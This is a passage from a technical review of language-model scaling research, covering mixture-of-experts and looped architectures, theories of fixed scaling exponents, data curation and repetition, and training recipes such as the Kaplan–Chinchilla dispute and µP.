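Suppose a layer has 64 experts with 100 million parameters each, and the router picks two of them for each token. The layer stores 6.4 billion parameters but uses only 200 million for each token. Training compute is then about six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, and using the stored parameters instead would overstate it by a factor of 32. The ratio of compute to stored parameters can therefore vary widely between models, even when they train on the same number of tokens. A forecast based on totals needs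 both the stored and active parameter counts, and probably the number and size of the experts as well.

How much this design saves in training is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed the existing comparisons and estimated a factor of at most 2. One study found slightly less than that, another suggested substantially less, and a third reported more but had not matched the compute of the models it compared. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as constant because they had no scaling experiments of their own. However, Chen and colleagues cite scaling laws that predict the advantage over dense transformers grows as budgets increase, with further gains from choosing the size of the experts well. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may also bring larger gains at larger scale.

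Looped transformers separate parameters and compute in the other direction. They send each token through the same layers several times, so the parameters in those layers are used repeatedly and compute exceeds 6ND. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the supply of text. With fresh text, Chen and colleagues found that the best number of passes was between one and two at every budget. When they restricted training to 100 million distinct tokens, repeated ten times, the best number rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. Adding passes took 2.2 times less compute to reach the best loss of a carefully tuned ordinary transformer.

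Their explanation is that a network memorizes repeated text in its stored parameters, so reusing them adds computation without adding room for memorization. A control experiment supports this, since giving each pass its own parameters removed the benefit. The value of an additional parameter therefore depends on how much new text is left to train it on, which counts against treating parameters, compute and data as interchangeable.

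Combining mixture-of-experts with looped layers may change the slope. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a mixture-of-experts model that looped its middle layers had a steeper compute curve than an unlooped model with nearly the same size and compute per token. The two models also differed in width, number of experts and attention set-up, so it is unclear whether looping caused the difference. The paper also lists cases outside ordinary language modelling, such as models of the forces between atoms, where building in the symmetries of physical space changed the exponents. It is a preprint by a single author who used AI assistance, and is more useful as a guide to the evidence than as an authority. Its examples suggest that an architecture is most likely to improve the exponent when its structure matches that of the task.

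### Why the exponents might be fixed

If most design changes don't affect the exponent, the reason may lie in the data. Many theorists think that the frequencies of patterns in text follow a power law and that networks learn the common patterns first. Loss would then fall as a power law too, and a different kind of text should give a different exponent.

Liu and Gore argue that three general features of language models produce the exponents, whatever the details of the text. The first concerns training time. A language model's last step, softmax, turns the network's scores into probabilities. Usually only a few next tokens are plausible, so the correct probabilities form a sharp peak, which softmax can produce only when the scores differ greatly. As the network approaches the right answer, the training signal weakens and progress slows. The loss then falls as τ^(−1/3), where τ is the sum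 of the optimizer's step sizes so far. When a model sees each token only once, τ is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, which gives the exponent of one third for data.

A network's width, m, limits how well it can represent concepts. The network stores each concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions, but language contains far more than m concepts, so the directions overlap and interfere. Two random directions in this space have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the loss from interference also falls as 1/m.

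Depth works differently because the layers of a trained transformer mostly make small, similar corrections to a running total, rather than building on each other in a strict hierarchy. When the errors in these corrections are partly independent, averaging across layers cancels some of the error, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. The evidence Liu and Gore cite favours this explanation over one in which the layers trace a smooth process in ever finer steps, which would make the loss fall as 1/ℓ³.

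Adding the three terms to a floor L₀ gives

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, the loss is lowest when its width term is twice its depth term, and the sum of the two terms then falls as N^(−1/3). If c_m, c_ℓ and c_D are the coefficients for width, depth and data, the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to c_D³ × c_m² × c_ℓ. Halving the depth coefficient therefore saves half the compute, halving the width coefficient saves three quarters, and halving the data coefficient saves seven eighths. Even if Liu and Gore are right that the exponents are fixed, engineering can still save a lot of compute, and they conclude that researchers should study the coefficients. They expect mixture-of-experts layers and looping to change the coefficients, especially c_ℓ, but not the exponents,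 as long as the three mechanisms still operate.

They tested the formula on eight public Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on DeepMind's Chinchilla data, and on the Farseer family of models. The evidence is strongest for the time exponent, which came out between 0.31 and 0.37 when they let it vary for four of the Pythia models. The evidence on width and depth is weaker because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes, and the Farseer models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so the two terms can't be separated.

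Other measurements fit less well. The theory predicts a compute exponent of 1/6 (0.167), but Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for their transformer and Chen and colleagues measured 0.111 for theirs. Liu and Gore claim only that the formula holds for large, well-trained models, and they excluded undertrained runs when they fitted the Chinchilla data. Fitted exponents also depend on the floor that researchers subtract, the tokenizer and the text. These factors may explain the low values. Because the formula may not hold for small models, an experiment on them could find a difference in slope that would disappear at a larger size.

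### Growing a network while it trains

Chen and colleagues claim to have found such a difference, and they expect it to last. They divide a transformer into a prelude that processes the input, a core, and a coda that produces the output. The network begins with two passes through the core. Partway through training, they copy the core so that there are four passes, and the copies then learn separately. Before each pass and before the coda, they also insert a boundary operator that rescales the numbers flowing through the network and adds back the prelude's output.

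Both changes are meant to avoid wasting depth. Each layer in a standard transformer adds its result to a running total. As the total grows, each new contribution becomes a smaller fraction of it, so late layers have little effect. The boundary operator shrinks the total so that later layers can still affect it. Growth is aimed at waste early in training. Networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so a deep network spends much of its early training running layers it cannot yet use. Chen and colleagues suggest that deeper networks waste a larger share of their depth in both ways. Larger budgets call for deeper networks, so the savings should grow with the budget.

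To test this, they trained eight families of models on compute budgets from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, tuning the settings separately for each family. The table gives the compute multipliers over a standard transformer.

| Change to the standard transformer | At 10¹⁸ operations | At 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| More layers only | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
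| More layers and boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Boundary operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra layers alone give a constant gain, while the gains from the operator and growth increase with scale. When the researchers made the networks wider without making them deeper, the operator's advantage stopped growing, as their explanation predicts. They also estimated how many layers pass before a network's provisional prediction comes close to its final one. At 10²⁰ operations, this took 36 layers in the grown network and 24 in the one that had the operator but did not grow.

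There is less evidence beyond 10²⁰ operations. The multiplier of 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ operations is based on only one grown model, with 7.4 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues did not report a standard transformer trained with the same compute, so that figure comes from comparing two fitted curves, as does the projection of 2.7 at 10²⁵.

The grown model's loss was 0.03 lower than its curve predicted, which is a small error by most standards. But even if the reducible loss was as high as 1, that error corresponds to about 30% of the compute, which is more than the whole rise from 1.6 at 10²⁰ operations to 1.8. A standard transformer might also have had a lower loss than predicted.

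The paper's 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 22 tasks, using about 20 times less compute. The researchers call this comparison indicative, because the training data differed and the GPT-3 score is an estimate. By their own fits, the new architecture reduces the compute needed for those tasks by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, so most of the factor of 20 must have come from other improvements since 2020.

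The exponent rises by only about 5%, from 0.1113 for the standard transformer to 0.1168 for the grown one. Gundlach and colleagues found a gap of nearly the same relative size between their retro and modern transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, and called those exponents near-identical. The two groups may disagree less about their data than about whether a 5% difference matters, which depends on how far budgets will grow.

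### What both papers allow, and a test

The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Liu and Gore say that exponents stay fixed if the underlying mechanisms do, and their formula assumes that depth stays constant throughout training, which is not true of a network that grows. The boundary operator might fit their theory in another way. If late layers in a standard transformer do less and less, its depth term falls more slowly than 1/ℓ, and restoring those layers' contribution would bring the loss closer to the predicted law. This would improve the measured exponent without changing the theoretical one. Both groups also accept that many design changes affect only the coefficients. For example, when Chen and colleagues gave each pass through the core its own parameters, efficiency improved by 6% to 8% in the networks that did not grow, and the gain showed no sign of increasing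 at larger budgets.

Simple arithmetic suggests a limit to what growth alone can add. If the prelude, the coda and each pass through the core each use one unit of compute per token, the network uses 4 units before it grows and 6 afterwards. If it processes the last 30% of its tokens after growing, which is near the best fraction in the experiments, it averages 4.6 units per token. Training the full-depth network from the start would use 6 units per token, or 1.3 times as much.

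Growing the network on this schedule cannot save more than that factor over fixed-depth networks with the same operator, unless starting shallow produces a better network than training at full depth on the same tokens. The measured advantage over the fixed-depth version rose from a factor of 1.09 at 10¹⁸ operations to 1.16 at 10²⁰. At that rate it would reach the limit before 10²⁴, so the projection to 10²⁵ exceeds the limit. Any further increase would have to come from the operator or from a schedule that grows the network more at larger compute budgets.

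Matched runs at about 10²³ operations, a third of what GPT-3 took, could largely settle whether the gain grows with scale. They would need a standard transformer, a fixed-depth network with the boundary operator and a grown network, all trained on the same text. The grown network's multiplier over the standard one should be about 2.2 at that scale if the exponents on Chen and colleagues' second dataset hold, but should stay near the 1.6 they found at 10²⁰ if the change affects only the coefficient. The same runs would test Liu and Gore's theory more directly, because under that theory all three curves should steepen towards an exponent of one sixth.

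The difference between 1.6 and 2.2 is only about 3.5% of the reducible loss, so careless tuning could hide or create it. When Chen and colleagues trained the network with the boundary operator using settings tuned for the standard transformer, its advantage was constant instead of growing with scale.

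## Data: why tokens are not interchangeable

A fair comparison of architectures has to use the same training text, because changing the text can alter the result more than most changes to the network. The scaling formulas have a single term for data, D, which counts every token equally. But developers discard most of the text they collect, and much of their work goes into deciding what to keep.

### From web pages to training text

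Many pipelines start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) converted it into a pool of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, then measured how each processing step affects models trained on the result. Their main score, Core, averages accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100. Unless noted otherwise, the scores below are for models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens.

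The first step is text extraction. A web page mixes prose with layout code, menus, advertisements and scripts, and an extraction program tries to keep only the prose. Several well-known datasets use the extracted text that Common Crawl supplies. Networks trained on that text scored 20.7, while networks trained on text from two stricter extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5. After extraction, simple rules remove spam and other obvious junk.

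The web also holds many copies of the same passages. Deduplication removes the extras, so the network memorizes less and trains on more varied text for the same number of tokens. The choice of deduplication algorithm made almost no difference when Li and colleagues compared two of them by training networks with 6.9 billion parameters, as the scores were within 0.2 points of each other.

The choice of method mattered a great deal in quality filtering, which scores each remaining document and keeps the best. The most successful filter was also one of the simplest, a small classifier called fastText. Li and colleagues trained it to tell good text from random web pages, using about 200,000 examples of each.

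| How the filter selects documents | Core score |
|---|---|
| No further filter | 27.5 |
| Other pages are likely to link to them | 26.1 |
| They differ in meaning from documents already kept | 27.1 |
| A classifier picks them from numerical summaries of their content | 27.2 |
| A language model judges them helpful | 28.6 |
| A small language model predicts their text well | 29.0 |
| The fastText classifier picks them | 30.2 |

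Results also depended on which examples of good text were used for filtering. The best examples were instructions with answers, together with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Networks with 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.0 when the data was filtered with these examples, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia and 37.5 for a mixture like the one behind GPT-3. Human judgments of quality were of limited use in finding text that improved performance.

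Li and colleagues' results show no sign of a quality threshold above which tokens are interchangeable, at least in the range they tried. Keeping the top 20% of documents gave a score of 38.7, the top 15% gave 39.8 and the top 10% gave 41.0. The moderate version of the commodity assumption needs such a threshold.

Developers often mix filtered web text with reputable sources such as Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and computer code. When these sources made up a third of the training text, they raised the score of C4 from 23.7 to 25.9 but lowered the score of Li and colleagues' own filtered collection from 31.1 to 29.9. Whether adding them helps evidently depends on the web text they replace.

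Generating synthetic text is the one step that creates new material. Developers have an existing model write explanations, exercises with worked solutions or new versions of web pages, usually to supply examples of skills that are rarely demonstrated online. The risk is that a model asked for a million exercises will produce many that are nearly alike.

In the final stage of training, often called the cool-down, developers shrink the optimizer's steps and switch to their best data. They have too little of this data to fill a whole training run, but it can make up a large share of the tokens used at the end. Li and colleagues ran two cool-downs, of 200 billion and 270 billion tokens, on a mixture of 70% web text that had passed a stricter filter and 30% mathematics, then averaged the parameters of the two resulting networks.

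### The same recipe with different datasets

Most claims about data are hard to check because laboratories change the text, the network and the settings at the same time. The DataComp-LM competition avoids this problem by fixing the architecture, settings and number of training tokens at each of five scales, which range from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. Participants choose a scale and submit a dataset, and the organizers' software tests the trained model on 53 tasks. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments themselves to provide a baseline.

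The scores of 23.7 for C4 and 31.1 for Li and colleagues' filtered collection come from this design, so N, D and C were identical. A larger network trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another heavily filtered public dataset, scored 37.3% on the exam questions of MMLU. With the same amount of text from Li and colleagues' collection, the score was 50.8%, and with half as much it was 38.3%. Their text therefore gave slightly better results than FineWeb-Edu with half the compute, and the same was true on Core and on the average of all 53 tasks.

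This is strong evidence against the replication reading of the commodity assumption, in which the same totals give the same model. The forecasting reading has more support. Across ten ways of curating text, scores from networks of 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from the 412-million-parameter networks and 0.98 with scores from networks of 2.8 billion parameters. A developer can therefore save compute by comparing datasets on small networks and expect the ranking to hold on larger ones, at least within this range.

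Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, adding code and mathematics to the web text. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% with 6.6 times the compute. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of data, since the two models also differ in other ways.

Later open projects, including Nemotron-CC, WebOrganizer and OLMo 2, built on the benchmark or its methods. The broadest controlled comparison that includes datasets from 2025 is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. For each year from 2019 to 2025, its researchers took one published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on the combinations. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb,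 whose curators trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

At 10¹⁹ operations, changing the text improved results on ten fairly easy benchmarks as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and changing the recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. The study describes the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. As compute multipliers, however, they overlap a good deal. Independent gains would multiply to about 44, but the study's figure for both changes together, 1.57 times a year, comes to about 15 over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern among architectural changes.

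### Which abilities a lower loss buys

Neither experiment compares datasets by loss, because each dataset would need its own test text and losses on different texts are not comparable. For example, a mathematics textbook is often easier to predict than a blog, though most people would find the textbook harder to understand.

Networks learn common patterns first, and the 2026 essay on the five conditions for scaling uses this to explain why curation works. Proofs are rare in raw web text, but curation can make them common, so that a smaller network can learn them from less text. The network still learns whatever is frequent in its data, but after curation a given reduction in loss brings more of the skills that developers want.

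*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by the same writer, applies this to two families of models. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. The essay attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and contains much synthetic mathematics, code and factual questions. Because Qwen3 had both more and better text, the comparison cannot separate quality from quantity. The writer also says the case rests on experience rather than detailed evidence.

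*Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives a clearer example, in the opposite direction. The Pile, a 2020 collection, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings. Models trained on it did worse on the benchmarks than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks are mainly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and patents probably help little with those. A test on legal or medical questions might have reversed the ranking.

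Training data can also help when it doesn't resemble the tests. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that mixing Python code into English text could effectively double the number of useful tokens, even when every test was in natural language. A developer who selected text only by its resemblance to the tests would have missed this gain.

### Whether pruning can beat the power law

Better text could improve the scaling curve by a constant factor or make it steeper. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argue for the second in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. A power law in data means each new example teaches the model less than the last, which suggests many examples are redundant. If a developer could discard those, error might fall much faster with each example that remains.

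Their theory concerns the perceptron, a simple learner that sorts examples into two classes by drawing a flat boundary between them. Examples close to the boundary are harder to classify than those far from it, but they reveal more about where it lies. With random examples, the error falls in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of examples. Keeping only the hard examples gives a lower error if examples are plentiful, but a higher one if they are scarce, because the learner then needs easy examples to find the rough position of the boundary.

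Discarding a fixed share of the data does not change the exponent in the long run. If a developer always keeps the hardest half, the error drops quickly at first and then returns to the 1/P law. To avoid that return, the developer has to keep a smaller and smaller share as the pool grows. The error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. This reduces training compute but not data collection, since the pool still has to grow faster than the set of examples used for training.

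Beating the power law by pruning data also requires an accurate ranking of the examples. If the preliminary model that ranks them has a boundary tilted 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of the pool gives no further improvement. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. In both cases, power-law scaling eventually returns.

Sorscher and colleagues found that image classifiers' errors fell faster than a power law on three standard datasets, though the gain on ImageNet, the largest, was modest. There, the best existing method of ranking images, and one of their own that needed less compute, could discard about 20% of the images without hurting accuracy. Most other ranking methods did worse. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), however, argues that methods which score each example separately are generally unsuitable when they keep 30% of the data or less, and so cannot beat the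 power law.

The results for language do not follow the perceptron theory closely. One filter that Li and colleagues tested removes documents with similar meanings. Two of Sorscher's co-authors had helped develop it, but it scored 27.1, slightly worse than the 27.5 without a filter. Keeping the text that a small model predicted most easily raised the score to 29.0, although under the theory it is better to keep hard examples when data are plentiful. A likely reason is that every label in the theory is correct, whereas much of the hardest text on the web is garbled or random and contains nothing useful to learn.

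The fastText filter kept only 10% of documents and helped a great deal. But it selects text that resembles questions and answers, and the tests consist largely of questions, so it may have helped by changing what the model learns rather than by removing redundancy. Li and colleagues' lead over FineWeb-Edu on Core grew from 5.4 points at 140 billion tokens to 7.0 points at 280 billion, but two measurements are too few to establish an exponent.

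Bahri, Dyer and colleagues gave a theoretical reason in 2021 to expect data to affect the slope. They argued that the exponent depends strongly on the distribution of the inputs, particularly their dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which examples vary. Sorscher and colleagues cite machine-translation experiments in which the data exponent ranged from 0.35 to 0.48, depending on the language pair. These results are hard to reconcile with Liu and Gore's exponent of one third, though translation models may fall outside their theory.

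### What a repeated token is worth

Strict filtering leaves less text, and a developer who runs out has to use the same text again. One complete pass through the data is an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* replaces the token count D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller effective count,

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates that four passes through a dataset help a model about as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and 40 passes to 14.9 times. Under the paper's formula, the benefit never exceeds that of about 16 times as much fresh text, however long training continues. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size after one pass through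 178 billion tokens.

In this formula repetition can become useless but never harmful. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that it can be harmful. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. They measured the extra loss relative to fresh text at equal compute, and it closely followed

ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (number of epochs − 1) × N/U

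Here N includes the parameters that encode the vocabulary. A network with 300 million parameters and a budget of 6 billion tokens needs four epochs if it has 1.5 billion unique tokens. In that case z is 0.6 and the penalty is about 0.01 bits per byte. With 375 million unique tokens, it needs 16 epochs, z is 12, and the penalty is about 0.29 bits per byte. The penalty is nearly 25 times larger in the second case, although the parameter count, total token count and compute are the same.

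A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text in these experiments. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs when the budget was 20 tokens per parameter or less, and after about ten when it was 300. Under the older formula, the halfway point is roughly 25 epochs. Chai and Xiong trained models with up to 2 billion parameters and did not use weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameter values small and limits memorization. This may explain part of the gap. In both studies, repeating text a few times was only slightly worse than using fresh text.

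They also agree that, beyond some point, more compute can't make up for a lack of text. With half a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reach their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Past that point, using more compute for a larger network or more epochs raises the loss. When Chai and Xiong trained networks of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for 127 million parameters to about 4 for 2 billion.

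That limit depends on the training method. The best method in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines repetition, stronger measures against memorization, larger networks and the averaging of several separately trained models. Its estimated best loss with 200 million tokens would take the ordinary method 5.17 times as much data to match. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random parts of the input during training and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Engineering can therefore stretch a fixed supply of data, though this often takes much more compute.

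Even with the number of unique tokens and the number of epochs fixed, the loss depends on the order and kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained networks on the same text the same number of times in different orders. Repeating each portion several times in a row, rather than once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while shuffling the portions within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01. After 16 epochs on code, a small network's loss was 0.16 above its minimum, but on books it had not risen.

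The harm from repeating data limits how strictly a developer can filter. Li and colleagues' final collection contains 3.8 trillion tokens. A run of 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, would go through it about four times, which should do little harm. A much longer run would need a looser filter, new sources or synthetic text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* notes that its twelvefold gain from curation in small networks may shrink at the frontier, because large networks have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and developers now train them on far more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

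### Whether the dataset is what makes the model

After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, James Betker concluded in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that the dataset determines a model's behaviour, and that architecture, optimizer and settings are only means of delivering compute efficiently. With enough parameters and training time, he wrote, nearly every model trained on a given dataset converges to the same point, and image generators with quite different designs produce the same images.

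This reverses the commodity assumption by treating architecture as replaceable, compute as a bulk input, and data as the only input with no substitute. Betker gives no measurements, and his claim depends heavily on models having enough parameters and training time. An LSTM might eventually match a transformer on the same text, but it would need hundreds of times the compute if Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is even roughly right. The claim is more plausible for efficient modern architectures, where the choice of text may well matter more than the choice of design.

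Laboratories pay for text written to order even though web text is available to anyone, which suggests that they do not regard all text as interchangeable. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* puts the 2025 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-written examples and ratings, at about $1 billion each. Much of that money pays doctors, scientists and programmers to write questions and reasoning on particular subjects.

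The same essay states the main objection to large estimates of data's value. It defines high-quality data as text that matches the tasks people want a model to perform or, as a cynic would say, the benchmarks. One worry is contamination, where the test questions themselves are in the training text. A separate worry is targeting, where the training text resembles the test, so scores rise faster than general ability.

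Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, is easier to test for than targeting, where the data is chosen to resemble the tests. Li and colleagues searched their collection for questions from MMLU and from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, then removed the matches and trained the model again. Its score rose slightly on both tests, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag, so copied questions probably do not explain their results. The search would have missed reworded questions, however, and it could not detect targeting. Targeting remains possible because their best filter looks for text in the form of questions and answers, which is also the form of many of the tests.

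Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known case of this dispute. Microsoft trained these small models largely on synthetic textbook-style text and heavily filtered web pages, and they scored as well as much larger models. Supporters took this as proof that good data can replace scale, while critics suspected that the synthetic text was too close to the benchmarks. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored 69.9% on MMLU, 3.7 points above Llama 3 8B. Its lead was much larger on the rescaled average of all 53 tasks, where it scored 57.9 against 46.3. Text aimed at MMLU alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but text aimed at exam questions in general could. Microsoft has not released the training data, so outside researchers cannot search it for overlap with the benchmarks. Testing the models on questions written after training is the better check.

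Data's overall contribution to progress depends on how progress is measured. In their reconstruction of progress since 2012, Gundlach and colleagues judged that the literature supports an efficiency gain of at most about 3x from better data, and called the estimate highly uncertain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found a 12x gain over a shorter period. The first estimate is part of an analysis of progress in loss, while the second is based on benchmark accuracy, where curation should help most. The terminology is also confusing, because many estimates of "algorithmic progress" include better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term that way but says it is probably a misnomer.

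## The training recipe: the same inputs with different results

Two developers can use the same architecture, text, parameter count and compute and still get different models, because each also chooses a training recipe. The recipe includes the optimizer, its learning rate (the size of its steps), the batch size (how many tokens the network processes before each step) and the number format the chips use. Ideally, L(N, D) in the scaling formulas would be the loss of the best network of size N after the best possible training on D tokens. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) points out that in practice, researchers measure one configuration and hope it is close to the best.

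### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The clearest example is a disagreement about how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, concluded in 2022 that both grow as about C^0.5. With a thousand times the compute, the network should be 155 times larger and train on only 6.5 times as many tokens under Kaplan's rule, while both should grow about 32 times under the Chinchilla rule. Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so the error wasted a lot of compute.

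Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, because Kaplan's group had not matched it to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with networks of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They aimed to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's group had measured before a correction for batch size reduced it to 0.73. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages.

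| Set-up | Exponent for N | Best tokens per parameter, over all budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer included in the compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Last layer, shorter warmup and tuned optimizer settings, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's group left this layer out when they counted operations. Their count therefore missed about 10% of the arithmetic in the larger networks and about 90% in the smallest, so small runs appeared to use much less compute than they did.

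Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's group used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every network. Many small networks should have finished training before then but had to continue through the warmup, so they seemed to need more text than they did. As the compute budget grew, the best number of tokens rose only slowly, so most of the extra compute seemed to belong in a larger network. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

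Matching the learning rate decay to each run barely changed the exponent, although Hoffmann had attributed the different results to the decay. Matching it did lower the loss, and by more as budgets grew, but it hardly affected the best balance between parameters and tokens.

The remaining gap came from the optimizer settings. Kaplan's batches contained about 524,000 tokens, so a small network took only a few hundred steps in a well-planned run. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each network size. Smaller batches give noisier estimates of which way to change the parameters, so the researchers also made the AdamW optimizer average over more steps. With these changes, their rule predicted the size of Chinchilla to within 15%.

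Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion with very little training. They focused on the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers, which Kaplan's group had excluded from N. From the sizes of DeepMind's models they estimated that

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. A network with 1 million other parameters has 5.7 million in total, while one with 10 million has 20 million. Kaplan's count therefore grows tenfold while the whole network grows only 3.5-fold, which makes the best size appear to rise faster with compute than it does. At a billion parameters, the two counts differ by less than 5%.

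To test this, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula for 20 network sizes in Kaplan's range. When they counted parameters and compute as Kaplan's group had, they got an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's corrected ones. They also trained five networks with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. For these, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

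Both papers attribute the error to how Kaplan's group counted the parts of the network that deal with the vocabulary. They differ on warmup, which Pearce and Song did not examine. Pearce and Song explain the corrected exponent of 0.73 by counting alone, whereas Porian and colleagues obtained 0.717 by tuning the optimizer while keeping Kaplan's count and long warmup. How much each cause contributed to the error is therefore unsettled, but neither paper traces it to a property of language.

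These problems shrink with scale, which supports the commodity assumption. The last layer becomes a negligible share of the arithmetic, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and large networks are less sensitive to their settings. At the smallest budgets, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token, several times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Both changes made little difference at the largest budgets tested.

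But developers plan large runs from small ones, so errors at small scale can waste compute at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute a developer needed when following Kaplan's rule. The excess was small within the range Kaplan's group had tested and grew beyond it, though it stayed below a factor of ten over much of the range in use today.

Tuning also affected how predictable the results were. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer for each model size, a power law with a floor fitted the losses and extrapolated well to a larger run, but it extrapolated poorly in their other experiments. This is experimental evidence that smooth scaling curves depend on competent training.

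### Why the best learning rate changes with width

No developer can afford to train its largest network fifty times to find the best settings. Tuning a small network is cheaper, but its settings may not suit a larger one because the best learning rate changes as networks get wider.

Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and engineers choose the size of the weights so that the sum is around 1 for any number of inputs. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up instead of cancelling. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If the inputs are around 1 and the learning rate is 0.001, one step can change the sum by about 0.26 in a layer with 256 inputs. With 8,192 inputs,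 the change can reach 8.2, about eight times the original value.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes a solution called maximal update parametrization, or µP. For Adam, it divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width. The wider layer in the example is 32 times as wide, so its learning rate falls from 0.001 to about 0.00003, and the largest change in its output is again about 0.26. µP also has rules for the output layer, the initial weights and the attention scores. Correcting the learning rate alone is not enough, since wide transformers without the other changes still had a higher loss after the researchers tuned their learning rate.

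In one of the paper's tests, the best learning rate for an image classifier under the standard rules changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Using the narrow network's rate in the wide one gave very poor results or made training diverge. Under µP, the best rate stayed the same. The researchers also tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining. Someone who knows the right rule can therefore find good settings with little compute.

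But the rules need revision as methods change. The theory behind µP assumes an infinitely wide network, and the original method does not transfer weight decay. Adding layers causes more problems. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that, with the newer optimizer Muon, one extension of µP to deeper networks failed to keep the best learning rate stable, while another roughly succeeded.

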